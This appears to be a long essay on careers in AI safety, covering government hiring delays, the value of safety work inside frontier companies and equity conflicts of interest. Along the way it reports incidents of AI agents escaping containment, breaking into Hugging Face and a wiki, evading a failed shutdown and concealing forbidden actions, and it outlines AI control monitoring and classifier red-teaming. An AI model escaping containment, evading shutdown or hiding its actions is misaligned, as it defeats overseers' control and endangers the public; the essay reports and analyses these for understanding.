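An employer that takes six months to hire will also, on average, choose from a weaker list than it started with, because the strongest applicants tend to get other offers first. Some excellent people will wait because they care a great deal about public service or have savings, but an agency can't count on finding enough of them.

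### Why the rules exist

For much of the nineteenth century, American politicians gave federal jobs to their supporters and friends, a practice known as the spoils system. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace it with open competition. Most of the slow steps in the candidate's application come from that change. A public advertisement lets people without connections apply, and ranking applicants by set criteria makes it harder for a manager to hire a friend.

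These protections matter particularly for AI safety, because a minister who could staff a testing institute at will could fill it with people who would find nothing wrong with any model, and the public would have no easy way to tell. The EU's informal balance of nationalities also has a purpose, because twenty-seven countries have to accept the Office's decisions, and they would be less willing to do so if most of its staff came from two or three of them.

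Clearances protect secrets that testers may need to handle. For example, someone who checks whether a model can help design a biological weapon has to know what a correct answer looks like. Conflict-of-interest rules keep testers from having a financial stake in the results. A former Anthropic employee who still held $1 million in the company's shares would lose money if a bad test result lowered the share price. The Institute for Law & AI calls these rules vital but also among the biggest barriers to hiring from companies, because short-term recruits don't want to sell their shares for a few months of government work. Someone who left Anthropic soon after its listing couldn't sell most of their shares right away because of the lock-up.

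Some of the delay, however, does nothing to prevent patronage or spying. The Federation of American Scientists found that 90% of openly advertised federal posts relied entirely on a personnel officer's reading of the CV and a questionnaire in which applicants rated themselves. After months of waiting, the government could still rank a weaker applicant who claimed to be an expert above a better one who claimed only to be "proficient". Under the 2025 reform, agencies must use at least one real test of skill instead. The same research found that 26% of hiring managers did not know about quicker procedures that the law already allowed. A government could fix both problems without weakening its safeguards.

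Companies can hire quickly through friends and former colleagues, but this shuts out people who don't know anyone in San Francisco. If the friends are incompetent, shareholders usually bear most of the losses. On a frontier company's safety team, incompetent hires would also harm the public.

### How AISI grew quickly

AISI opened in 2023 and grew to around 250 staff in about two years. About 90 of them were technical, and it has since passed 100 technical staff. It paid better than the rest of the civil service and was open to applicants of most nationalities. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the British government had deliberately spared it much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government".

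AISI started with £100 million, which let it plan for a large team. The American centre's funding in mid-2025 was $10 million a year, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because AISI's was initial funding and the American figure is annual. Still, $10 million would employ only about 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

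AISI had all these advantages at once, so we can't tell from its growth how much each contributed. Its openness to foreigners probably mattered a lot. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that very few AI specialists have European nationality, and that many of them move to the United States for higher pay. AISI could hire Americans and Indians as well as those Europeans.

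Two of AISI's advantages would be hard for another government to copy. London already had a large community of AI researchers, whereas the EU AI Office has to find specialists willing to live in Brussels. AISI also had no law to enforce. Uuk pointed out that many of its staff may be able to work only on advanced models, while the Office has well over 100 responsibilities, including fining companies. A regulator also has to hire lawyers and inspectors, and it has more reason to follow procedure because companies can challenge its decisions.

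There is little public evidence on whether AISI keeps the people it recruits. Headcount growth doesn't show retention, because an institute that hired 60 researchers in a year and lost 50 would still have grown. Jade Leung, one of AISI's best-known recruits, is still there. Friederike Grosse-Holz left for the EU AI Office's safety unit, though others have moved the opposite way. These cases are too few to establish a turnover rate. AISI probably loses some researchers to better-paying employers, because two years of testing frontier models there would make someone the kind of evaluator METR has trouble finding.

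### What other recruiters can do

The most obvious remedy for slow hiring is direct-hire authority, which lets American agencies appoint a qualified person without rating and ranking every applicant. The Biden administration allowed this for several kinds of AI job as part of its AI Talent Surge, a campaign to bring specialists into government. The White House reported 250 AI hires by October 2024 (Frazier, 2025, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*). Direct hiring probably helped, though money and attention from the White House must have helped too.

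Four months later, the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 staff at NIST, the parent agency of what is now CAISI. All were on probation, the trial period when federal employees have the least protection. New hires are the most likely to be on probation, so a government that hires quickly can lose its new staff just as quickly when policy changes. Candidates who remember this will reasonably ask for more security or choose another employer. Direct hiring also doesn't shorten the security clearance process.

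#### Faster decisions

OPM hopes to reach its 80-day target mostly by cutting repeated work. The *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) mentions quicker background checks, pools of candidates, and lists of qualified applicants that agencies share. With a shared list, someone who came second for a post at one agency can get an offer from another without applying again. OPM's goal for 2026 is an average of three hires per advertisement.

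Shared lists work best for jobs that many agencies need to fill, such as accountancy. Few agencies need someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a good runner-up for such a job may have joined a company by the time a second agency calls. In March 2026 OPM was still using the 2024 figure of 101 days as its baseline, so official figures don't yet show whether its reforms have shortened the wait.

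The Institute for Law & AI suggests a more modest change, employing recruiters who understand the field. Personnel staff who don't may reject good people, because standard government filters look for advanced degrees and long employment histories, while some independent safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree and an unusual CV. Better recruiters would help agencies choose between applicants, but they could do little about a pay ceiling or a clearance backlog.

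A nonprofit can change how it hires within a week. It can promise every finalist a decision by a fixed date, shorten the work trial, or offer a job to a fellow whose supervisor has already watched them work for months. A fellowship is in effect a long work trial that someone else has paid for. But a nonprofit that hires fellows risks drawing from a small circle and missing people who could not do a fellowship because of their families or jobs. A bad hire also does more damage in a team of 35 than in a company of 5,000.

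#### Special pay

Higher pay doesn't shorten the hiring process, but it makes more people willing to wait. The fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists proposes combining higher pay with faster hiring at a larger American centre, called CAISI+. The centre would have direct-hire powers, exemption from the ordinary hiring competition, senior scientific pay scales and retention bonuses. It would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff about 12 to 18 months after the expansion began, which would give it roughly as many as AISI, or somewhat more.

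Running the centre would cost an estimated $67 million to $155 million a year, on top of $155 million to $275 million to set it up. The plan addresses more of the obstacles than any single change to the hiring rules would, but it depends on Congress providing the money every year. The memo recommends multi-year funding and a foundation that could cover a shortfall, but neither would have protected probationary staff in 2025.

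#### Fixed terms and secondments

A researcher who would refuse to work for government pay for ten years might accept it for two. On a secondment, the researcher keeps a job elsewhere and returns to it afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI compares three ways the US government can bring in such temporary staff.

| Route | Who can come | Typical time to arrange | Pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
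| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Three to six months, sometimes a year | The agency and the lender agree who pays | No one from a for-profit company |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the expertise | Can be fast, but internal reviews may slow it | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or none if the recruit waives it | Can't do the work of the agency's regular staff |
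| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category, but often anyone | Weeks or months | Ordinary federal pay | Some categories allow only 30 to 60 days, or 130 days a year |

Secondments help most with pay. The lending organisation can keep paying the researcher's full salary, and a charitable foundation can cover the cost, so METR could send someone to CAISSI at no cost to taxpayers. A secondment lasts up to two years, and the two sides can extend it once for up to two more. They have to negotiate an agreement beforehand, which is slow the first time and easier afterwards.

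The law's weakness is that it excludes companies, where most people with experience of frontier models work. A secondment from METR to the government also leaves METR one evaluator short, so the field gains only if the person is more useful in government or learns something there. Congress could open secondments to companies, as the Institute for Law & AI suggests, with safeguards against undue influence. The safeguards would have to be strong, because a researcher on OpenAI's payroll who tested OpenAI's models for the government would be judging the work of people who would soon decide on the researcher's promotion.

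Short terms waste some of the effort spent on hiring. If a recruit on a two-year term waits six months after arriving for access to classified work, they spend a quarter of the term without it.

#### A reserve for emergencies

Governments sometimes need experts within days, for example if someone steals a frontier model's weights or an AI agent spreads across computer networks. The Institute for Law & AI argues that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that people working at the frontier will have more current knowledge. It proposes a national AI reserve corps, whose members the government would vet, clear and train together in advance. They would keep their ordinary jobs until an emergency and, like military reservists, have pay and job protection when called up. They would serve as special government employees, who work for the government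 only part of the year and face somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules.

The reserve would get the slow steps done before they become urgent. The Institute considers it the only one of its six proposals that might meet the need by itself. It also proposes contracts with outside organisations that keep experts on call. Research centres such as RAND and MITRE already have such links with the government and many staff with security clearances.

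The reserve is still a proposal, so it has no track record. It could fail just when the government needed it, because if a model escaped from a company's control, the company would want its best security people working on its own response. Many researchers at frontier companies are foreign nationals who could not get an American clearance. A reserve would also leave everyday testing to whatever permanent staff the agency had managed to hire.

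#### Training more people

Fellowships and junior posts create new evaluators, which none of the measures so far would do, and governments have begun to use them. In July 2026, OPM told agencies to prepare separate hiring plans for AI and other technology jobs, and to aim for at least 33% of their outside recruits to be early in their careers, according to MeriTalk's *OPM tells agencies to prioritize tech talent in FY 2027 hiring plans*. Junior recruits have fewer rival offers and rarely own shares in an AI company, so they avoid two of the obstacles that keep senior people out.

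Beginners also need someone to teach them. An institute with five experienced evaluators can't train 30 beginners and also test every new model. Those who learn the work become attractive to companies, and a government may train people for two years and then lose them to a company such as Anthropic. Some of them will do safety work there, and a few may come back, but the agency still has posts to fill. Some federal recruits leave even sooner. In the 2023 financial year, 33,802 civil servants of all kinds quit with less than a year of service.

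A government that can afford only one or two of these measures should probably start by training its managers to use the direct-hire powers they already have, because this is cheap and needs no new law. If most of the jobs require clearances, it should spend the money on more investigators instead.

### Timing the applications

Candidates can allow for slow government hiring by applying to governments first. Someone who wants to compare all four offers at the beginning of September would need to apply to the federal agency and the EU AI Office by March, to the nonprofit in June and to the company in late July. The dates will rarely line up this neatly, partly because the right vacancy may not be open in March. Even so, applying to the slowest employers first is better than applying to all four on the same day, which is what the researcher in the example did.

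If the company's offer arrives early, it is worth asking immediately for more time, until a specific date. A company that has spent weeks choosing someone will often wait another week or two, but is much less likely to wait four months. It is also worth telling the other employers about the deadline. A nonprofit may be able to move its work trial earlier, and an agency with direct-hire powers may be able to do the same with an interview. An agency running a ranked competition usually can't speed up, even if the manager wants to.

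Before applying for a government job, applicants can ask whether it needs a clearance, at what level, and whether new staff can start on unclassified work while they wait. In the United States, people can't apply for a clearance on their own, because an agency or contractor has to sponsor them. Investigators will ask about foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Cannabis counts even in states that allow it, such as California, because it remains illegal under federal law. Past use doesn't always disqualify an applicant, but lying about it on the form is a crime.

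Candidates who own shares in AI companies should ask the agency's ethics officials which shares they would have to sell, which decisions they would have to stay out of if they kept any, and what restrictions would apply after they left the agency. Federal agencies commonly make a tentative offer before the background check and a final one after it, so it is safer not to resign from another job until the final offer arrives.

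Some people take a company job while they wait for a security clearance. This is reasonable if they are honest with themselves about how likely they are to leave. Someone who joins a company in April, where no equity vests for the first year, and gets a government start date the following February will have to give up all the equity or ask the government to wait.

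## Whether safety work inside a company changes what the company does

Safety staff have changed how frontier companies monitor and contain their models. It is much harder to find a public case in which they kept a company from training or releasing a model before something had gone wrong. The belief that a frontier company is the best place for safety work therefore holds for some jobs and not for others. It depends on four premises:

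1. Frontier companies have models, computing power and information that outsiders lack.
2. Important safety work needs those things.
3. The results change what the company trains, releases or withholds.
4. The benefit is greater than the help the work gives to a company that may itself be adding to the danger.

The argument for a particular job needs all four. Someone may accept that a company's safety team is well equipped and influential and still think nobody should help the company.

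### What employees have that outsiders lack

Companies have more resources for safety work. Their employees can study a model before its release, read its training records, and inspect its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. Anthropic uses a small share of its computing power for safety, but even that is probably more than any nonprofit could afford.

Outsiders get some access, but it is usually brief. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research in for six days (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Critics thought this was too little time. An employee could have worked on the problem for months.

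Employees can also get their research used in a model sooner than outsiders can. An outside researcher has to publish a finding, and then someone at the company has to read it, believe it and find time to try it. A researcher on the company's safety team can take the result straight to the people who train the model. This can save months, which matters more the sooner someone expects dangerous AI.

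New recruits to a company's safety team get access to only some of its information and resources. Companies can restrict their most sensitive plans to senior staff, and safety teams compete with other teams for computing power. Candidates should therefore ask what information and computing power the team they would join can use.

### Which work needs inside access

Some work at Anthropic would be nearly impossible anywhere else, such as finding out why its model, Claude, misbehaved. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes investigations of incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such an investigation often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone with the transcript can read it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than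 earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. To study unwritten steps, an investigator has to inspect the model's activations, which requires access to its weights.

Another example is training Claude's character. The team described on Anthropic's *Alignment* page develops the methods, practice environments and data that train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. Carlsmith, who joined to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, acknowledged the serious objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such a document. If so, a better document would do little good, even if writing it requires working inside the company.

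Researchers outside the companies have also done influential work. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to do harm. In one common arrangement, a weaker but more trusted model checks everything a stronger model writes and passes suspicious cases to a person. Redwood didn't need the newest model to study this, because researchers can instruct an ordinary model to attempt sabotage. Frontier companies later adopted the approach.

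Independent researchers, who had far less access to the facts than OpenAI's employees, also revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. According to Nolan, OpenAI had reportedly known about this for months without disclosing it, and has since conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues explain that their team at Google DeepMind chooses problems partly by comparative advantage, meaning what it can do better than others. Candidates can apply the same test to a job at a company. Someone who would spend the year using published methods to study small models that anyone can download would use little of what the company has.

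Working outside a company also suits people with an untested idea of their own, since most junior staff at a company strengthen an existing research programme. One researcher who was about to join a company's safety team observed that most of the field's promising programmes had begun outside the companies, which adopted them once they showed promise.

### Changes that safety staff helped to bring about

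Excellent research may still have no effect on the model the company sells. The clearest evidence that it sometimes does comes from Anthropic, which now monitors models in everyday use with tools based on its interpretability team's methods for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Safety staff caused this change directly by doing the research behind the monitors. Incidents also helped. Lindsey gives Claude's misbehaviour as one reason the team turned from seeking a complete theory of neural networks to work that can produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. But a monitor changes less than refusing to release the model would, because Anthropic still trains and sells the same model, with a better chance of noticing when it misbehaves.

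#### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has stopped training twice in two months. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources towards safety at the same time.

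OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the halt to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules on which abilities require which safeguards. That evidence came from evaluators who tested the model, and it mattered because someone had written the rule. This is probably the best public example of safety work contributing to a halt. But the break-in happened at about the same time, so it's impossible to tell whether the test result would have been enough on its own.

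The pause in September followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, and used it to query an outside chatbot about a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

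OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned one model's training run and planned to start a new run. During the pause, it decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It isn't publicly known who made that judgement, or whether safety staff alone could have blocked the release.

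OpenAI then introduced permanent controls. Most importantly, it said in October that it was cutting off internet access while it trained frontier models, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, added that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also began to require safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explained that a training job should now stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that the system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

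The 35 seconds start only when a person or a program triggers the shutdown. In September the alert alone took up to 15 minutes, so a model could still do a lot of damage before the shutdown begins. Even so, a working shutdown would have saved more than two hours.

The incident clearly caused the September pause, but outside pressure may have made the later controls stricter. The US Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and around the end of the pause the California attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry. Safety staff probably designed many of the controls, though OpenAI hasn't published who proposed what. Their most visible contribution was a monitor, built before the escape, that let the company learn of it within minutes.

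### Decisions that went the other way

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, saw the change as Anthropic giving up a "veneer of safety". She also argued, in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its models do today.

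Competition is the most likely cause of the change, but the critics' accounts don't show whether Anthropic's safety staff resisted it, accepted it or helped to write it. Some people who care about safety have doubts about fixed promises to pause. Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, told Wiblin that if a model might be dangerous but nobody could be sure, he would ask whether a pause might persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they might laugh and carry on.

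The change still weakened the position of the company's evaluators. An evaluator who found a dangerous ability in a model could once point to a written promise to stop, but would now have to persuade the leadership that stopping was wise. Anthropic still sets itself safety goals with deadlines, and has met at least one early. But that goal was for research the company would do, and did not require it to hold anything back.

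OpenAI has a longer history of disappointing its safety staff. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike and some of his colleagues had pressed the leadership for years without success, and he said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That October, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI.

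A dispute in the autumn of 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

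Nobody outside the company knows exactly what the researchers shared, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI punished them for their views. But OpenAI did lose its technical contact for METR's investigation, and someone who was working on its commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. A safety team can lose its influence quickly when that influence depends on a few people and the leadership stops trusting them.

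Public cases are a poor sample of what safety teams do. Companies announce new safeguards, and people who resign in protest explain why. The public doesn't hear about a researcher who quietly persuades a colleague to fix a training method, or one who loses the argument and stays. Still, the known cases suggest that safety staff have more say over how a company builds a model than over whether it builds one. When a company does stop, it usually does so after an incident, and then relies on whatever tests and monitors its staff have ready.

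### Whether the benefit outweighs the help to the company

A safety researcher who reduces the danger from one company's models may also help that company build more dangerous ones. In November 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic, Carlsmith gave two reasons for taking the job anyway.

Carlsmith thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance. A frontier company can do some useful things better than others can, such as studying alarming behaviour in the most capable models, publishing the results, and telling governments credibly that the technology is dangerous. He considered Anthropic unusually likely to do these things and expected the benefit to outweigh the harm it does by intensifying the race between companies. He also felt worse about the future when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic. He was not very confident, noting that anyone who imagines a world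 without Anthropic must also imagine what its employees would be doing instead. He was also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when that would require a large sacrifice.

Carlsmith's other reason doesn't depend on Anthropic being good. A particular job can reduce harm even at a harmful organisation, although joining one usually does harm because new staff usually strengthen whatever it is already doing. A safety inspector at a badly run chemical plant may prevent an explosion, even if the town would be better off without the plant. Carlsmith said some people he knew were right to work at organisations he thought much worse than Anthropic.

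He also put the chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought that no company had an adequate plan to prevent this. He wrote that a wiser world would not allow any of these companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with today's knowledge. He expected to receive shares in Anthropic, which gave him a reason to think well of it. But someone who only wanted to justify a lucrative job would be unlikely to criticize his future employer so much.

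#### The argument for joining none of them

One critic advises every software engineer who asks about joining a frontier company not to do it. The critic argues that these companies mainly produce research that brings superintelligence closer, and that none of them is on course to make it safe. On this view, safety research done there either goes straight into the next model or gives the company an excuse to continue, and an additional safety researcher can't slow the race because the most reckless company sets the pace. The critic would trust a company that could notice its safety efforts were failing and then stop, but thinks no major company could. The critic recommends that people who could work at these companies go into policy or join nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research instead.

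A reader argued that somebody has to make the companies' models safe, and another opponent of company work replied that outsiders could write a good manual for ordinary engineers to apply. OpenAI's failed shutdown is evidence against this. People already knew that a company should stop a model that escapes onto the internet. The hard part was making the shutdown work within OpenAI's own systems, which outsiders couldn't do.

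OpenAI's pauses are also some evidence that these companies do sometimes stop. But one pause lasted about two weeks and the other 11 days, and both followed incidents. They give little reason to expect that a company would stop for a year because its researchers were worried.

An invented example gives a rough idea of how much one person speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose a company brings it forward by six months and its 2,000 technical staff all contribute equally, so that each brings it forward by about 2.2 hours. A safety researcher who contributes a tenth as much brings it forward by 13 minutes. If dangerous AI arrived 13 minutes sooner, the roughly 1,100 people who worked on AI safety full time in 2025 would lose about 57 working hours between them, or a week and a half of one person's work, which a competent researcher should be able to make up for.

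But staff do not contribute equally. The few alignment researchers who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback may have sped up AI development far more than most of their colleagues. If a technique brought dangerous AI forward by one month, those 1,100 people would lose about 92 years of work between them. Most safety researchers will never invent anything so useful to the company, but any who might do so should think hard about whether to develop it there.

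#### Safety as a reputation

The example also leaves out what a safety team does for a company's reputation. This is the main concern of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI that it has warned could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its safety branding to appeal to investors, employees and the public.

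The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the MisAnthropic Statement. Its signatories complained that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitment to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and a former OpenAI researcher, Gretchen Krueger, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

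People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words, but would not agree on what it should do instead. The signatories don't make Carlsmith's comparison between the actual world and one without Anthropic, and they don't tell safety researchers to resign. Their complaint still matters to a candidate, because if a well-known researcher's arrival helps convince a senator that Anthropic can regulate itself, that could do more harm than the researcher's work does good. A little-known engineer who repairs a shutdown system adds almost nothing to the company's reputation.

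Mowshowitz (2026) explains much of the disagreement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. If careful engineering and a sincere concern for safety can solve the problem, Anthropic has a reasonable chance, and more good staff would improve it. If the problem is much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. A person who believes the problem is that hard would do better to work on slowing all the companies down.

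Containment and monitoring are useful even to people who want to halt the AI race, because they should also want to keep models from escaping in the meantime. The argument against joining an AI company is more persuasive for research whose benefits depend on the company using it wisely years from now.

### What automation leaves for people to do

AI systems now do some safety research themselves, so one more human researcher may add less than before. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

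This is a striking result, but the agents could measure the failure again after trying each method and keep whatever worked. There may be no such measure for a frontier model that hides its intentions. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a much larger one.

Anthropic has had a similar success with its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. It uses them to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find a way past them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building its own method for finding such weaknesses, one at least as good as the hundreds of paid participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal with an automated system in October, almost three months early. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but success is fairly easy to check, because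 an attack either gets past the classifier or doesn't.

Current models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers estimated that people would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, guessing would reach 60% about once in 25 tries, so the best of several models could have done it by luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

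These results suggest that an extra person adds least where a team already has a good measure of a failure and needs someone to try out fixes. Teams still need people to decide which failures matter, invent ways to measure them, and notice when an agent has improved the score without solving the problem. If agents produce 100 times as many proposals, good judgement becomes more valuable, because somebody has to choose among them. The agents may also learn to do this, perhaps soon, so planning a long career around their present weaknesses would be unwise.

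Automation gives the companies a further advantage. A thousand research agents need a lot of computing power, and the companies can use their strongest models before anyone else. A person with good judgement could therefore direct more research while working at a company than at a nonprofit, if the company gives the safety team enough computing power.

### Which company safety jobs are worth taking

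The case for working inside a company is strongest when the work needs the company's own systems, would take effect soon, and would help even if its leaders were careless.

| Kind of work | Case for doing it at a company | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Containing, monitoring and securing the company's models | Strong | Only staff can build these controls into the company's systems |
| Investigating why a model misbehaved | Strong | The evidence may be in activations that outsiders can't see |
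| Evaluating models before release | Strong if a bad result can delay the release | Without that power, the evaluator only advises |
| Training a model's character | Uncertain | It helps only if the model behaves as its training intends |
| Trying out fixes for measured failures in small open models | Weak | Outsiders can do it, and AI agents already do it well |
| Policy and public communication | Weak for anyone who doubts the company | The work strengthens the company's reputation and influence |
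| A junior job taken in order to change the company's strategy | Weak | Much more senior people have tried this and failed |

Two jobs with the same title can differ in how much they affect what the company does. An "alignment researcher" may spend the year building a monitor that runs on every conversation, or writing papers that nobody on the training team reads. Seniority also matters, because someone who can delay a release has a much stronger case for joining than someone who has no say in it.

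A candidate can learn a lot by asking the safety team for a company decision that it changed in the past year. The best answer would be a specific delay, redesign or cancelled release that happened before any incident forced it. A list of published papers wouldn't show whether the team affects the company's decisions. The candidate can also ask who can stop a training run outside working hours, how much computing power the team received last quarter, and what happened the last time it disagreed with the people launching a product. Some of the answers will be confidential, but a team with real influence should be able to describe at least one case in general terms.

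A strong case for the work is not enough to show that a particular person should take the job, because someone else might do it equally well. A high salary is a poor reason to assume that the jobs in the weak rows are important.

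## The conditions that come with a company job

A safety job at a frontier company comes with terms that can make it harder to do honestly. The company usually pays its safety staff partly in shares, requires them to keep its secrets and reviews some of what they publish. It may ask for further promises when they leave. Other employees accept much the same terms, but a safety researcher is more likely to have to recommend something that costs the company money, or to want to warn people outside it.

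### How equity creates a conflict of interest

Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million in vested shares and finds that a new model can help people break into the computers that run power stations. She thinks the company needs six months to fix this before release. If the delay cuts the share price by 20%, she loses $200,000, nearly seven months' pay on a $350,000 salary. Any unvested shares also lose 20% of their value.

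Her recommendation may not determine whether there is a delay. If it raises the chance of one by ten percentage points, it costs her $20,000 on average. The executives who make the decision face the whole loss, usually on much larger holdings. Staff equity at Anthropic averaged $43.9 million per employee at the offering price, so a 20% fall would cost employees an average of about $8.8 million each.

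The 20% is an assumption, and a delay might cost much less. Anthropic's shares fell by about 20% in their first two days of trading, even though there was no delay.

Shares also give the evaluator a reason to be careful, because a disaster would lower their price. But that reason is too weak, because the price can't fall below zero, however much harm the model does to everyone else. If a disaster would cut the price by 80%, she would expect to lose less by releasing the model at once than by waiting, unless the chance of a disaster was above 25%. People who depend on the power stations would want the company to wait at a far lower risk.

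Some employees doubt that their shares affect their judgement. One Anthropic employee with equity wrote in a public discussion that they could hardly remember thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for commercially costly measures. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

Experiments suggest that having a stake in the outcome can bias how people read evidence. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a real lawsuit, assigned them to opposite sides and offered them money for correctly predicting the judge's award. Students playing the plaintiff predicted higher awards than those playing the defendant. When students learned their side before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. An evaluator who already owns shares in the company when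 she reads the test results is more like the students who learned their side first. Professional evaluators may resist the bias better than students do, but they also have far more money at stake.

Anthropic applies the same principle to some of the people who oversee it. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Most of them have a lot of money in the company.

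### Ways to reduce the conflict

| Remedy | What the 20% fall costs the evaluator | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of shares | Nothing | She still depends on the company for her salary |
| Selling shares once they vest | A fifth of whatever she hasn't sold | She still has unvested shares |
| Pledging half to charity | $100,000 | The charity loses money too |
| Refusing the shares | Nothing | She earns much less than her colleagues |

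The best remedy for the evaluator is cash of equal value instead of shares, though the company would have to agree. In the earlier example of three offers, the company's shares were worth $250,000 a year at the starting price. Paying that in cash to 100 safety researchers would cost $25 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing every 12 hours in the first half of 2026. But a single candidate is unlikely to win this change. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its pay offers, according to Axios.

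Shareholders can now sell some Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the first batch covers up to 316 million shares, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Most other shares remain under the lock-up. Private companies may also exclude newcomers from the sales they organise. For example, Anthropic's sale in early 2026 was open only to people with at least a year at the company, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026).

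An evaluator at a listed company also has to avoid insider trading. If she knows that an important model has just failed a test, selling her shares before investors find out could be a crime. A preset trading plan avoids this by fixing the dates or prices of her sales in advance, while she has no such information. In July 2026 Anthropic was considering such plans for all its staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. The plans would especially suit safety staff, whose holdings would shrink on schedule whatever the test results.

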